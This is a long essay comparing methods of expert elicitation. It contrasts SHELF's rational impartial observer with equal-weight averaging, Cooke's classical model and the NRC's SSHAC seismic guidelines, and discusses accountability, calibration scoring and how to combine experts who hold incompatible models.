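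A more recent study suggests the opposite about width. Watts, Hamoodi and colleagues (2026), in *Pain score distribution*, asked seven elbow surgeons about pain one year after a badly broken elbow, on a scale from 0 to 50. The surgeons estimated the typical score after a total elbow replacement and how much higher it would be after a partial one. The group then gave probabilities for a "rational independent observer". In this table, "middle half" means the distance between the lower and upper quartiles.

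| | Surgeons' medians | Width of surgeons' middle halves | Observer's median | Width of observer's middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain after total replacement | 10 to 16 | 2 to 8 | 13.6 | 6.2 |
| Extra pain after partial replacement | 0 to 10 | 2 to 8 | 3.4 | 7.4 |

For both quantities, the observer was less certain than six of the seven surgeons. An observer ought to be less certain when experts disagree, and this result is hard to reconcile with groupthink.

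Because Watts and colleagues published every surgeon's quartiles, readers can also look for signs of averaging. Only one surgeon thought a score below 10 after total replacement was at all likely, with a probability of a half. The average over all seven is about 0.1, but the group gave the observer a probability of 0.2, so it apparently took the lone surgeon more seriously than an average would. On the difference between the operations, the group said the observer would think values above and below 4 equally likely, and 4 is exactly the mean of the seven private medians. This could be a coincidence. The group also gave the observer a 0.3 probability that the partial replacement would hurt less, whereas the surgeons' own probabilities average less than 0.2. The article mentions a discussion of the evidence but doesn't report the arguments that produced these numbers, so the wider curve is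 reassuring but not fully explained.

The facilitator had a hidden average as a yardstick, as EFSA suggests. That may have helped, and so may having the surgeons give quartiles privately before the group answered in probabilities. One study on each side is not enough to tell. Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to compare the main procedures properly. They add that it is hard to know whether discussion improved anyone's judgement unless the experts give private estimates again afterwards. It is therefore still unclear how SHELF's discussion usually affects the spread of opinion, and whether it should.

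### Why health-care guidance prefers averaging

Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) considered these risks when they drew up a standard procedure for health-care decisions in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*. They recommend that at least five experts give their judgements individually and that the analyst then average the distributions with equal weights. The experts may talk to each other and revise their answers, but each keeps a separate distribution.

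Their main reason is that striving for consensus can erase real differences between experts. Doctors often disagree because they treat different patients, and a decision maker who sees only the agreed curve may never learn this. They also worry about biases in group discussion and the difficulty of getting busy clinicians into one room before a deadline.

Bojke and colleagues also ran a computer experiment in which participants learned about an invented medical problem from simulated data, stated their beliefs, saw a summary of a group's answers and could then revise their own. Those who revised were no more or less accurate than those who didn't, and Bojke and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on the benefits of repeated rounds. The experiment is weak evidence about SHELF, though, because participants saw other people's numbers without hearing their reasons. Participants also chose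 whether to revise, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

The preference for averaging is therefore mostly a judgement about which mistake is worse. The researchers acknowledge in their longer report, *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making* (2021), that almost none of the choices had empirical evidence behind them. They also allow group discussion where experts may need it to produce a distribution at all, for example with an early technology or an abstract quantity that nobody has observed.

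*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols for Healthcare Decision* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) is a task force report published by ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research. Soares and colleagues warn that consensus methods may reduce the variation between experts and so make the final distribution "artificially narrower". They say that SHELF's question about the observer is meant to prevent this, but that asking it requires an experienced facilitator. They do not measure the narrowing. The report is also not fully independent of the British procedure, since Soares, Colson and Bojke worked on both.

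Soares and colleagues suggest SHELF for rare diseases and new technologies, where experts need each other's help to form a view. They think consensus methods may be less suitable for deciding whether to fund further research. This makes sense because research is worth more when people know less, so a distribution that is too narrow makes a useful study look not worth funding.

They also describe the observer as a fallback, for use if consensus doesn't come naturally, whereas O'Hagan has the experts speak for the observer from the start of the group judgement. The difference matters because asking first for the experts' own consensus invites the negotiation that the observer was meant to prevent.

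The two camps draw opposite conclusions from strong disagreement. Bojke and colleagues average so that the disagreement will show in the result. Dallow and colleagues advise against averaging when experts disagree strongly, because the result may represent nobody. They average when the experts already largely agree, and may then show them the average and ask whether it reasonably represents what an independent observer might believe. Watts and colleagues likewise ruled out averaging because their surgeons disagreed too much.

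Averaging experts' distributions preserves their disagreements, but it also preserves misunderstandings, as it would have for the doctors who were thinking of different patients. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings, at the risk of removing disagreements that ought to stay. Strictly speaking, narrowness is an objection only to how people use SHELF, since a rational observer who hears an unresolved disagreement will have a wide distribution. But this doesn't help a client decide whether to trust a narrow distribution they have received.

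### Keeping the disagreement visible

The easiest remedy is to publish the private curves beside the group's. SHELF's record already includes the private judgements, so this requires little more than an extra graph. Readers can then see where the observer's curve differs from the average, as they can in the elbow study. However, the private curves date from before the discussion, so if B has since changed their mind, the graph shows a disagreement that no longer exists.

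A second private round would fix this. In the IDEA protocol, another structured procedure, experts discuss their first estimates and then give new ones privately, and an analyst averages the new estimates. Hanea and colleagues report that in a few sets of IDEA data, experts mostly stayed close to their first answers and moved only when they heard a good reason. SHELF could add this step and still ask about the observer afterwards. The extra round would take time, and it might focus the experts on their own numbers just before the facilitator asks them to set those numbers aside. For an important decision, it still seems worthwhile.

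Recording dissent is also useful, as long as the record states what the expert disagrees with. In *Integrating expert opinion with clinical trial data to extrapolate long-term survival* (2019), experts on a leukaemia treatment met in an anonymous web chat, which should have made it easier to contradict a famous colleague. The facilitator explained the observer and showed the experts modelled survival figures, and anyone who still disagreed with the figures at the end gave their own. But the experts were apparently judging whether they themselves found the figures right, not whether an observer would. In SHELF, an expert can expect a higher value than the observer does without dissenting, but an expert who thinks that the group has misdescribed the observer is dissenting, and a reader needs to know about that.

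The most informative remedy is to run the decision model separately for each expert. In the survival example, a health service might pay for the treatment only if it expects at least 13% of patients to survive. If we spread each quarter of an expert's probability evenly over its interval, A expects about 10% to survive, B 11% and C 15%, so the service would pay only if it used C's distribution. The observer's expectation would probably be near 12%, just below the threshold, and the service ought to know that its decision depends on how far the panel believed C. If the threshold were 9%, the service would pay whichever expert's distribution it used, and it would hardly matter whether the observer's curve was a judgement or a compromise.

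Checking whether the experts' differences affect the choice takes more runs when there are several inputs. The motor neurone trial had five probabilities and three experts, so an analyst could do three runs, each using one expert's answers to all five questions, or 243 runs to cover every combination of answers. Three runs are probably enough. They should use the experts' views from after the discussion, which is another reason for a second private round.

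Dallow and colleagues did something similar when a panel failed to agree. The company was planning a trial in a rare disease, and the experts had to judge how many patients on placebo would have a flare-up. To enter, patients needed at least two flare-ups in the previous year and four weeks of stable treatment. One outside physician suspected that doctors eager to enrol their patients would temporarily cut back the usual treatment to provoke flare-ups, then restore it in time to qualify. The trial would then fill up with stable patients who rarely had flare-ups. Another outside physician expected doctors to follow the rules.

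After a long discussion, the panel kept two distributions, one from the physician who trusted the doctors and one from everybody else. The team calculated the trial's chance of success under each and took both results to the company's governance boards. It also reworded the entry criteria to make the trick harder.

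## Who is answerable for the distribution

The 2035 group decided that the observer would assign a 20% chance to the rate of long-term illness rising by more than 4%. Suppose the rate rises by 10%, hospitals run short of nurses, and a parliamentary committee investigates. The committee could ask how the group arrived at 20%, whether earlier distributions produced this way had been accurate, and who will defend this one.

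A distribution can be accountable in three ways. It is traceable if an outsider can follow how its numbers were produced. It is checkable if someone can compare it, or others from the same source, with what happened. It has an owner if a named person will answer for it. A method can provide one of these without the others. A weather program may have an excellent record even though nobody can explain its individual forecasts, and an engineer may sign for a figure without writing down the reasons.

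### Cooke's case against impartial experts

Roger Cooke's "rational consensus" is mainly about tracing and checking. Louis Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement – Calibration and combination*, consider a government that must decide on evacuations and food bans after a nuclear accident. The experts disagree, and each view suits some interests and harms others, so a government that follows one expert will look biased.

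Goossens and Cooke think looking for an impartial expert fails because experts have jobs, mortgages and reputations, and because the evidence is uncertain, so they would disagree even without these interests. Goossens and Cooke are also dissatisfied with giving a large number of experts equal weight. They call the result a political consensus, and warn that wealthy interests can fund more institutes and so supply more of the experts.

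They solve this by having the parties commit to a method of choosing and combining experts before anyone knows the result. A party that dislikes the result can still reject it, but then has to explain what is wrong with the method and why it accepted that method earlier. Aspinall (2013), in *Expert Elicitation*, adds that no participant has to adopt the result as a personal belief. SHELF likewise does not require experts to adopt the observer's distribution as their own belief. The two approaches differ in timing, because Cooke's participants accept a method before they know whom it will favour, while SHELF's experts accept a number they can see and could have bargained over.

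The method has to deserve this commitment, so Goossens and Cooke set four conditions. Cooke's own procedure, known as the classical model, was designed to meet them:

| Principle | What it requires | How the classical model meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutability | Reviewers can see the experts' names, their answers and the calculations, and can reproduce the result | The result follows from the answers by a published formula |
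| Empirical control | Somebody tests the experts' probabilities against data | Experts also answer questions with known answers |
| Neutrality | The method encourages experts to say what they really think | Honest answers give an expert the best expected score |
| Fairness | Nobody judges the experts before processing their answers | Experts start equal, and only their scores set their weights |

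Goossens and Cooke describe these principles as necessary but not sufficient. Someone could accept all four and still reject the classical model, but would have to say what further condition the model violates. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) acknowledge that some in the field reject the model, but they know of nobody who has proposed such a condition.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

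The questions with known answers are called seed questions. For each one, an expert usually gives a median, a value with a 5% chance of being too high and a value with a 5% chance of being too low. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true value below the low figure, nine between it and the median, nine between the median and the high figure, and one above that. Two invented experts might do as follows:

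| | Below the low figure | Low figure to median | Median to high figure | Above the high figure | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Cautious expert | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Overconfident expert | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

To get the score, the analyst compares the observed shares s with the expected shares p (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05) by calculating

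I = Σ s × ln(s / p).

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get a value of I at least as large as the one observed. For the overconfident expert, this probability is about 1 in 170.

As Aspinall explains, the analyst multiplies this score by a second one, which measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are. Otherwise an expert could do well by giving very wide ranges every time. Even if the overconfident expert's concentration score is twice the cautious expert's, the cautious and overconfident experts' weights are in the ratio 0.97 to 0.012, so the overconfident expert gets about 1% of the total. The final distribution is a linear pool with these weights.

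In the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021), Cooke answers O'Hagan's question about whose probability the pooled distribution represents. He says it belongs to any rational agent whose own probabilities agree with it. The same is true of every consistent distribution, including a terrible one, so this doesn't identify anyone who is accountable for the result. Cooke relies instead on the prior commitment and the test scores. Each expert can defend their own answers and the analyst can defend the arithmetic, but nobody owns the pooled distribution in the ordinary sense.

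### The observer judged by the same principles

Goossens and Cooke's objection to impartial experts applies to the people who decide what the rational impartial observer believes, since they may benefit if their own argument is judged to have persuaded the observer. It doesn't apply directly to the observer, who isn't an expert and has no financial interests. The other half of the objection also has some force, because two impartial observers with different priors can disagree. A defender of SHELF can reply that its experts need to agree only on what the observer would believe, not on the quantity itself.

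The observer is fair by definition, but the experts who speak for the observer already have opinions about each other. Aspinall compared a group of reservoir engineers' scores on seed questions with the weights they had given one another, and found large discrepancies. He also cites research by Mark Burgman and colleagues in which experts largely agreed about which of them were best but were poor at predicting who would perform well. Experts' opinions of each other matter less when the panel can examine an argument than when the observer has to take something on trust, such as expert B's feel for how patients decline, because the panel may then be relying on B's reputation.

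On neutrality, SHELF gives experts no reward for honesty. Someone who wants a low figure can write down a low private judgement and argue for it, and only the other experts and the facilitator can prevent this. The classical model has a limited advantage here because it can reward honesty only on questions whose answers somebody will know. An expert with an interest in the outcome could answer the seed questions honestly, earn a large weight, and then distort the answer that matters. Cooke accepts that experts could game the system but thinks it would be easy to spot, and recalls suspecting only one expert in one panel of being influenced by business interests.

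Empirical control is the hardest principle for the observer to satisfy. The 2035 observer existed for one afternoon and had made no earlier forecasts, and no one can question this observer about the 20%. Someone could ask the experts what the observer would say, but their answer would be a new judgement, made from memory by whichever experts were available.

Goossens and Cooke argue that a test is always possible in principle. Nobody consults experts about the speed of light, because physicists have measured it, or about the existence of God, because there are no experts in the relevant sense. Expert judgement is useful when related quantities have been measured but the quantity itself has not. For example, toxicologists can't poison people to find a lethal dose, but they have data on other species. Engineers may be unable to measure how widely a toxic cloud has spread after 50 kilometres,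 but they can measure it after one. On this argument, the 2035 panel could have taken a test on past changes in illness rates or on rates in other countries. Finding a suitable test is much harder for something without close precedents, such as an AI catastrophe.

### Who wrote the observer's answer

SHELF does better on scrutability, although its records separate people from what they said. As O'Hagan explains in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, the SHELF1 template lists everyone present with their expertise, training and any conflicts of interest. The SHELF2 template records the judgements and discussion for each quantity, with letters in place of the experts' names.

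Identifying speakers by letter presumably helps them speak freely. A health official, for example, may want to say that a government programme isn't working without having their name attached to the remark. But it also prevents a reader from connecting an argument with a conflict of interest. If SHELF1 lists a participant who advises a drug company, and SHELF2 records that Expert F persuaded the group to lower its estimate, the reader can't tell whether they are the same person. Cooke's principle calls for names and answers to be open to peer review, which need not mean open to everybody. SHELF could meet it by confidentially giving an independent reviewer the key that links the letters to the names.

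The facilitator's influence is also hard to see in the record. The facilitator chooses the three values put to the group, ends and summarises the discussion and, according to O'Hagan, needs to feel that the final judgements are reasonable for the observer. The experts confirm the summaries and approve the final curve, so the facilitator can't impose an answer. But a group that wants to finish will probably reconsider a figure that the facilitator keeps questioning. The client, who defined the original problem, recruited the experts and drafted the dossier, has some influence too.

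If the parliamentary committee called all these people, the experts could say that 20% was the observer's probability and not theirs, the facilitator could say that the figure came from the experts, and the Department of Health could say that it had relied on independent advice. All three statements would be true, and the committee would still have nobody to hold answerable for the 20%.

This gap comes from confusing the person who holds the belief with the people who wrote it down. The observer who holds it is fictional, but the experts really did state that an impartial outsider could reasonably believe this after hearing what they had heard. If the distribution is understood as their advice, the committee can fairly ask them why they gave it. An expert who privately expected a bigger rise can answer without pretending to have believed the 20%. The facilitator is answerable for whether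 the experts heard every argument and had to defend their figures.

SHELF doesn't state this division of responsibility, so a participant may reasonably leave the workshop thinking that someone else is the author.

### What an audit trail and a later score can do

O'Hagan's main reply to such worries is that the completed templates give a "traceable account" of how the group reached its distribution, so users can judge how far to adopt it. This reply is largely justified, and many published forecasts come with less documentation. But the account is only as good as the facilitator's notes, as the missing challenge to the 20% showed.

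A group distribution can also be scored once the true value is known. Cooke asks in the interview why users of the Sheffield method don't test their results against observations. Williams and colleagues did so with ten known quantities, and the idea of the observer allows others to do the same. If the true value falls outside the middle 90% of the observer's distribution, the panel may have been wrong, but a single outcome proves little because this should happen to even a perfectly calibrated panel one time in ten.

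Organisations that often use SHELF could learn much more. GlaxoSmithKline used it in more than 30 studies in two years, and a drug trial usually reports long before 2035. If 30 trials reported and the panels were reliable, about three results should fall outside the middle 90% of their distributions, after allowing for chance variation in the trials themselves. Nine or more would fall outside only about once in 500 such series. The company would have to choose carefully which results to count, because its boards can cancel a trial when the distribution looks discouraging and then never learn whether the panel was too pessimistic. Even so, the count would give the company's workshops a track record, although no single observer can have one.

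SHELF facilitators already ask experts to practise on another quantity. They could also choose one with a known answer, record the group's curve and publish how well it matched the answer. One question wouldn't reveal much about a panel, but the results would accumulate over many workshops with almost no extra work.

The classical model assumes that an expert who does well on the seed questions will also do well on the question of interest. Hanea and Nane say that the best seed questions concern the same subject and have answers that will become known shortly after the elicitation. For a question about vaccination rates in 2030, an ideal seed question would be about recent rates that are due to appear in an official report next month. Analysts often have to settle for old data or a related subject. In one case, experts had to assess a new combination of parasite and oyster species, so the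 seed questions were about other combinations. Hanea and Nane say that researchers don't yet know how well experts extrapolate from related subjects. They also cite two studies in which experts who were good at judging single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

O'Hagan also worries that people who select test questions may unconsciously prefer those with surprising answers, which would make sensible experts look overconfident. His Heathrow experiment suggests that people are bad at judging the extreme values that the classical model asks for. He adds that most of the evidence that performance weights work comes from using some test questions to predict results on others, so it doesn't directly test performance on the questions clients wanted answered.

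Cooke calls it a "bald assumption" that performance on seed questions can't represent performance on the real ones. He asks whether critics would give equal weight to two experts if one had been accurate and informative on the seed questions and the other wildly overconfident. Most people wouldn't, which seems a good reason to give the overconfident expert less influence but a weaker reason to trust the exact weights. Robert Clemen found that performance weights beat equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies, though Cooke argues that Clemen's test was biased against performance weights. In a later analysis of 62 studies, they did better in 72%, and Cooke reports 84% after adding newer studies and using more of the seed questions to set the weights. He also notes that in some studies people did later observe the quantities of interest.

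Each method has an advantage that could be added to the other. The classical model tests experts before anyone uses their answers, while SHELF produces reasons that an outsider can dispute. A SHELF panel could answer a few seed questions before its main task, as long as the dossier didn't contain the answers. Neither method, however, specifies who will defend the final distribution.

### Ownership in seismic hazard studies

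American engineers who estimate earthquake risk for nuclear plants faced the same problem and chose a different solution. Two large studies in the 1980s used expert judgement to assess the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, and their results differed significantly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and an industry research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how to run such studies. The NRC published the committee's guidelines as *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997).

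The committee wanted a study to represent the centre, body and range of views in the "informed technical community". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range covers the highest and lowest values worth including. The community was partly hypothetical, because it consisted of the relevant specialists as they would be if they had all seen the study's data and taken part in its discussions.

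Like SHELF's observer, this community is hypothetical and is assumed to have heard everything. But it has many members, and a distribution that represents them shows how informed specialists' views vary, whereas the observer's distribution shows how unsure one outsider should be. The two distributions can differ. If every specialist relied on the same doubtful map of a fault, their views would be close together, but an observer who knew this should be very unsure.

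A study team can't interview an imaginary community, and surveying the real one gives it the views of people who haven't seen the study's data. Practitioners seem to have found the informed technical community's centre, body and range hard to determine, since a US Geological Survey report (2009) on more than a decade of experience has a section on finding them. The NRC's next guidance, *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012), revised some of the original vocabulary because its meaning had shifted. It recommended, for example, no longer calling the process "expert elicitation", a term decision analysts use for something quite different.

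The target is now the centre, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations". Under the old wording, a team might feel obliged to include a theory because some specialists believed it. Under the current guidance, the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), teams should leave out interpretations they don't find credible rather than include them with small weights for the sake of inclusiveness. They must also document their reasons for including, excluding and weighting each model. This lets readers examine the team's reasoning instead of relying on a claim about what an imaginary community would have thought, which nobody can check.

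The guidance also separates jobs that SHELF's experts do at the same time. "Resource experts" explain data without promoting a theory. "Proponent experts" argue for a particular model and defend it against criticism. A technical integration team evaluates what it has heard, builds the hazard model and chooses the weights, and neither group of experts owns the result. A specialist on the team may argue for their own theory, provided that everyone knows they have switched roles and that they return to being impartial afterwards. Some who did this later revealed weaknesses in their own models or even recommended against using them.

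The team's leader must ensure that its members, "collectively and individually", take full intellectual ownership of the final model. A member can't explain a questionable weight by saying that an imaginary community would have chosen it. In the most elaborate kind of study, where separate experts build their own models and a facilitator combines them, the NRC lists both the experts and the facilitator as owners. That seems right, because whoever decides how to combine people's judgements helps determine the result.

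A separate review panel follows the work from the beginning, comments while the team can still make changes, and writes a closure letter at the end. Its members must judge whether the team considered the relevant evidence and justified its choices, not whether they agree with the model.

These studies record where judgments came from and who is responsible for them, but their results are hard to check. The NRC says that no quantitative test can prove that a team has captured the right range, and that confidence has to come from following the process properly and from the panel's endorsement. This is understandable when the hazard includes ground shaking expected once in 10,000 years, but it means that a well-documented study by a respected team could be badly wrong for a very long time before anyone noticed.

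### Whether SHELF could borrow the ownership rule

SHELF could adopt most of this rule by adding a page of signed statements to its record. Each expert would state that they consider the distribution a reasonable belief for an impartial outsider who had heard the discussion, and that they are willing to explain why. In the survival example, B could sign for the observer's 10% while still thinking survival above 20% hardly possible. The facilitator would state that the record includes the important challenges and the experts' replies. Remarks could stay anonymous because the experts would be signing only the distribution.

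An outside reviewer would also help. The NRC expects at least two even for its simplest studies, and wants them involved before the end because a problem found late may mean repeating most of the work. For a one-day workshop, one reviewer could read the dossier and the list of experts beforehand and the record afterwards. That would be affordable for a government forecast, though probably not for every minor input to a model.

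SHELF's experts have much less time than a seismic team, which may hold three workshops and several other meetings and then write a detailed report. It would be unreasonable to ask them to take ownership of a curve they first saw at the end of the day, when they want to leave. The organiser could send them the draft record and ask for signatures a week later. If someone then had second thoughts, the group would have to reopen the judgement or publish the objection, and either would be better than recording an agreement that someone no longer shared.

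Signing could also distort the answer. O'Hagan notes that experts may give wider ranges when they fear the consequences of being wrong, and a panel that expects a parliamentary inquiry might make the observer very uncertain about every quantity. Other experts might push the observer towards their own opinion because it is the easiest to defend in public. This would undo much of the benefit of asking about an observer. The statement should therefore make the experts answerable for whether the advice was reasonable given what the workshop had heard, not for whether the quantity later turned out to be near the middle of the distribution.

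## Experts who hold incompatible models

Experts can give the observer's distribution only if they can work out what a rational, impartial person would believe. This is hardest when the experts disagree about how the system they are assessing works.

Suppose a harbour owner wants to know how far a quay will sink over the next 20 years. Two geologists agree that the quay stands on clay, and they use the same formula for how clay compresses under a load. One thinks the clay is slightly softer and predicts 11 cm, while the other predicts 9 cm. They disagree about a parameter, a number inside a model they share. A laboratory test on a sample of the clay would move both towards the same answer, and 10 cm is a sensible guess in the meantime.

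Now suppose one geologist thinks the quay stands on rock and predicts it will sink 0 cm, while the other thinks it stands on clay and predicts 10 cm. Each gives a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm. They disagree about the model, and 5 cm is a poor guess because the quay would sink less than that on rock and more on this clay.

The distinction isn't always sharp. A statistician could write a larger model in which the choice between rock and clay is one more parameter. This works well if both geologists accept that a borehole would settle the matter, but much less well if they can't agree on what would count as evidence.

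### The case against combining

The best-known doubts about combining such experts' judgments come from climate research. David Keith raised the question in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments* (*Climatic Change*, 1996). CCSP's *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft chapter of a US government report that Keith helped to write, cites his paper to support its advice that, when experts hold different views, it is often best to work out what each view implies for the decision, so that the decision maker can see whether the differences matter.

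The number of experts who hold a view does not give the probability that the view is correct, partly because the experts are not a random sample. Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, recommends inviting people from every major school of thought, so the number who hold each view depends partly on who was invited. CCSP adds that a lone outlier may be right and everyone else wrong.

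In slides that draw on a 2014 review, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan recommends displaying the range of experts' judgements instead of combining them, and warns that if experts use very different models, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgement. O'Hagan answers the same complaint with the rational impartial observer.

In 1995, Morgan and Keith asked leading climate scientists about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. All but one gave broadly similar distributions. They disagreed much more about a closely related quantity, the temperature difference between the poles and the equator. CCSP notes that climate sensitivity had been widely discussed, so some of the agreement may have come from hearing the same figures. When Morgan and two colleagues later asked forest ecologists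 how a doubling of carbon dioxide would change the carbon stored in forests, some disagreed about whether it would go up or down.

Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010), in *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, interviewed 14 experts. For a moderate increase in the forces that warm the climate, the experts' median estimates of warming between 2000 and 2050 ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 °C, and the middle halves of some of their distributions didn't overlap. When that happens, one expert gives at least a 75% chance that warming will stay below a certain value, while another gives at least a 75% chance that it will exceed that value. These figures don't show why the experts disagreed, and some experts may have differed only about parameters.

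Another study suggests that an agreed statement can conceal uncertainty. Morgan, Keith and a colleague asked 24 specialists how strongly airborne particles affect the planet's energy balance. CCSP compares their answers with the 90% range in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Thirteen gave 90% ranges that extended clearly below the panel's range, and seven gave ranges that extended above it. The panel may have been overconfident, or it may have had good evidence that some of the specialists lacked.

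### Why analysts combine anyway

*Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* accepts that it is sometimes reasonable to give a decision maker each expert's distribution separately. But a larger model often needs a single distribution as an input. Its other inputs may have disputed models too, and the combinations can soon produce too many versions of the calculation to show a committee.

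Leaving out the probabilities also has a drawback. Ho, Budescu and colleagues point out in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* that researchers often publish emission scenarios without probabilities because the future is so uncertain. Some users then pick a few scenarios or assume that all are equally likely. Either way, they are weighting the scenarios themselves, probably with less thought than the experts would have. Ho and colleagues therefore asked experts for probabilities.

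These are good reasons to want a combined distribution. They don't justify every way of making one, as the quay shows.

### Two humps and one hump

If the owner considers rock and clay equally likely, the owner should use a mixture that gives half the probability to each geologist's curve. The mixture has one peak at 0 cm and another at 10 cm, with only about 0.1% of the probability between 3 and 7 cm.

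The mixture has a mean of 5 and a variance of 26, of which 1 comes from the geologists' own uncertainty and 25 from the gap between their estimates. A single normal curve with the same mean and variance puts about 30% of the probability between 3 and 7 cm, where neither geologist expects the truth to be. The logarithmic pool is worse still, since it is a normal curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 1 and puts 95% of the probability in that range.

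Suppose a contractor offers the owner a cheap ramp that works only if the quay sinks by 3 to 7 cm. Buying it would almost certainly waste the money, but it looks like a reasonable gamble under the single normal curve and a bargain under the logarithmic pool.

SHELF's usual method can produce this mistake even if the experts describe the observer's beliefs perfectly. Suppose the facilitator asks about 0, 5 and 10 cm. An observer who holds the mixture gives probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 that the quay will sink by less than these amounts. A normal curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 7.4 passes through all three points, so nobody has a reason to question it, yet it puts 21% of the probability between 3 and 7 cm.

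The check on the ends of the curve would catch part of the problem. This curve gives a 10% chance that the quay will rise by more than 4.5 cm, which would astonish the observer, so the group would choose a narrower one. But a narrower curve puts more probability in the middle. The normal curve with a variance of 26 would probably pass the check, and it puts 30% there.

According to *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, the software offers standard families such as the normal, gamma, beta and lognormal. None of them can have one peak at 0 and another at 10 cm. A beta curve can pile up at the two ends of its range, but that is a different shape. A facilitator who suspects two peaks can ask what probability the observer would give to a result between 3 and 7 cm. If it is very low, the group shouldn't use a standard curve.

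### What a coherent observer would do

A coherent observer would keep the two models apart. The observer would give each model a weight, which is the probability that it is correct, and keep a separate distribution for how far the quay would sink if it were. With a weight w on clay,

p(x) = (1 − w) × p(x | rock) + w × p(x | clay).

This looks like a linear pool, but it weights models rather than people. If three more geologists argue for clay based on the same old map, w should hardly change.

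Toxicologists have used a method of this kind. Morgan describes work by John Evans and colleagues on whether low doses of formaldehyde cause cancer. The experts judged the relative likelihood of each branch of a probability tree, where the branches were alternative models of how the body processes the chemical and how the chemical then does harm. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* likewise recommends elicitation for questions about a model's structure as well as for numbers.

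A SHELF panel could do the same for the observer. The geologist who believes the quay stands on rock can give clay some weight on the observer's behalf, and may even accept the other geologist's description of how far the quay would sink on clay.

Keeping the models apart matters more when a calculation has several inputs. Suppose the owner also needs to know how far the quay will tilt and how many drains will break, and both depend on whether there is rock or clay underneath. If a computer draws each input separately from its own mixture, it will often combine the sinking expected on rock with the tilting expected on clay. With two inputs and equal weights, half the draws mix the two models, and with five inputs 94% do. The computer should first choose rock or clay, then draw every input from that model.

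Morgan says that analysts should definitely not combine experts' distributions that will feed a non-linear model, in which doubling an input need not double its effect. This seems too strict for a mixture with only one uncertain input, because the average damage is then the weighted average of the damage under rock and under clay, whatever the shape of the damage function. The warning is right about single-humped curves and about several inputs pooled one by one.

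The observer should also allow for both models being wrong. The rock might slope, for example, so that one end of the quay rests on it and the other on clay. If the observer assigns a 10% probability to neither model being right and spreads it evenly from −10 to 20 cm, the chance of a result between 3 and 7 cm rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. Millner, Calel and colleagues note in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty* that climate experts know the strengths and weaknesses of their models and can allow for them in their probabilities. An observer who has heard an honest discussion between the experts could do the same.

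### Where the weights come from

If the geologists agree on how likely the evidence is under each model, the observer can start with initial weights and update them using Bayes' theorem. Suppose the observer gives clay and rock equal weight, and a survey then finds that the quay has sunk slightly since last year. If both geologists agree that this result is five times as likely on clay as on rock, the weight on clay should rise from 0.5 to 0.83.

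But if the rock geologist says that a lorry hit the surveyor's reference mark and that the result means nothing, the weight should stay at 0.5. Disagreements like this are common. Morgan often brought along a junior colleague who would point out when an expert's answer seemed to conflict with another group's published work. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the work and changed the answer. More often the expert knew about it and discounted it, for example because of doubts about how the group had calibrated its instruments.

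The observer can treat the survey's reliability as another uncertain quantity and give it a probability. This solves the problem if the geologists agree about how often lorries hit reference marks. But if each of them judges whether a lorry hit the mark by whether the survey supports their own model, they will just disagree about the survey's reliability instead. This often happens with incompatible models, because a model affects which measurements its holder trusts, which past cases seem relevant and which results seem to need explaining.

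If the models get equal weights, the result depends on how the panel counts them. Splitting clay into soft clay and stiff clay makes three models, and equal weights then give clay two thirds of the probability instead of half. SHELF's advice that the observer would see merit in every opinion rules out a weight of zero for a serious model, but it is equally consistent with a weight of 0.2 or 0.8.

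### Whether the evidence allows only one answer

Philosophers disagree about whether the single rational degree of belief that the panel is looking for exists. According to the view called uniqueness, a body of evidence allows only one rational degree of belief in any claim. According to permissivism, it sometimes allows more than one. Both sides accept that people with different evidence can rationally disagree, so their dispute is about people who have exactly the same evidence.

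Roger White defended uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). Suppose a juror believes a defendant is guilty but accepts that believing the opposite would be just as rational on the same evidence. White argues that the juror might as well have taken a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. If this seems absurd, the evidence presumably didn't support both beliefs.

Permissivists can reply that the juror has standards for weighing evidence, such as how much coincidence to tolerate or how much to prefer a simple explanation. Someone who trusts their own standards has a reason to prefer the belief those standards support, even if they accept that someone else could rationally have different ones. A belief caused by a pill wouldn't be based on those standards. The usual subjective view of probability is permissive because it doesn't require a particular prior.

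If uniqueness is true, there is one correct weight for clay once the dossier and the discussion have fixed what the observer knows, and a panel that chooses another has made a mistake. The phrase "the rational impartial observer" would then refer to a single distribution, but the panel would still need a way to find the weight. Two geologists who share all their evidence and still disagree couldn't both be fully rational. Each would probably think the other had made the error, and they would disagree about the observer's distribution for the same reason.

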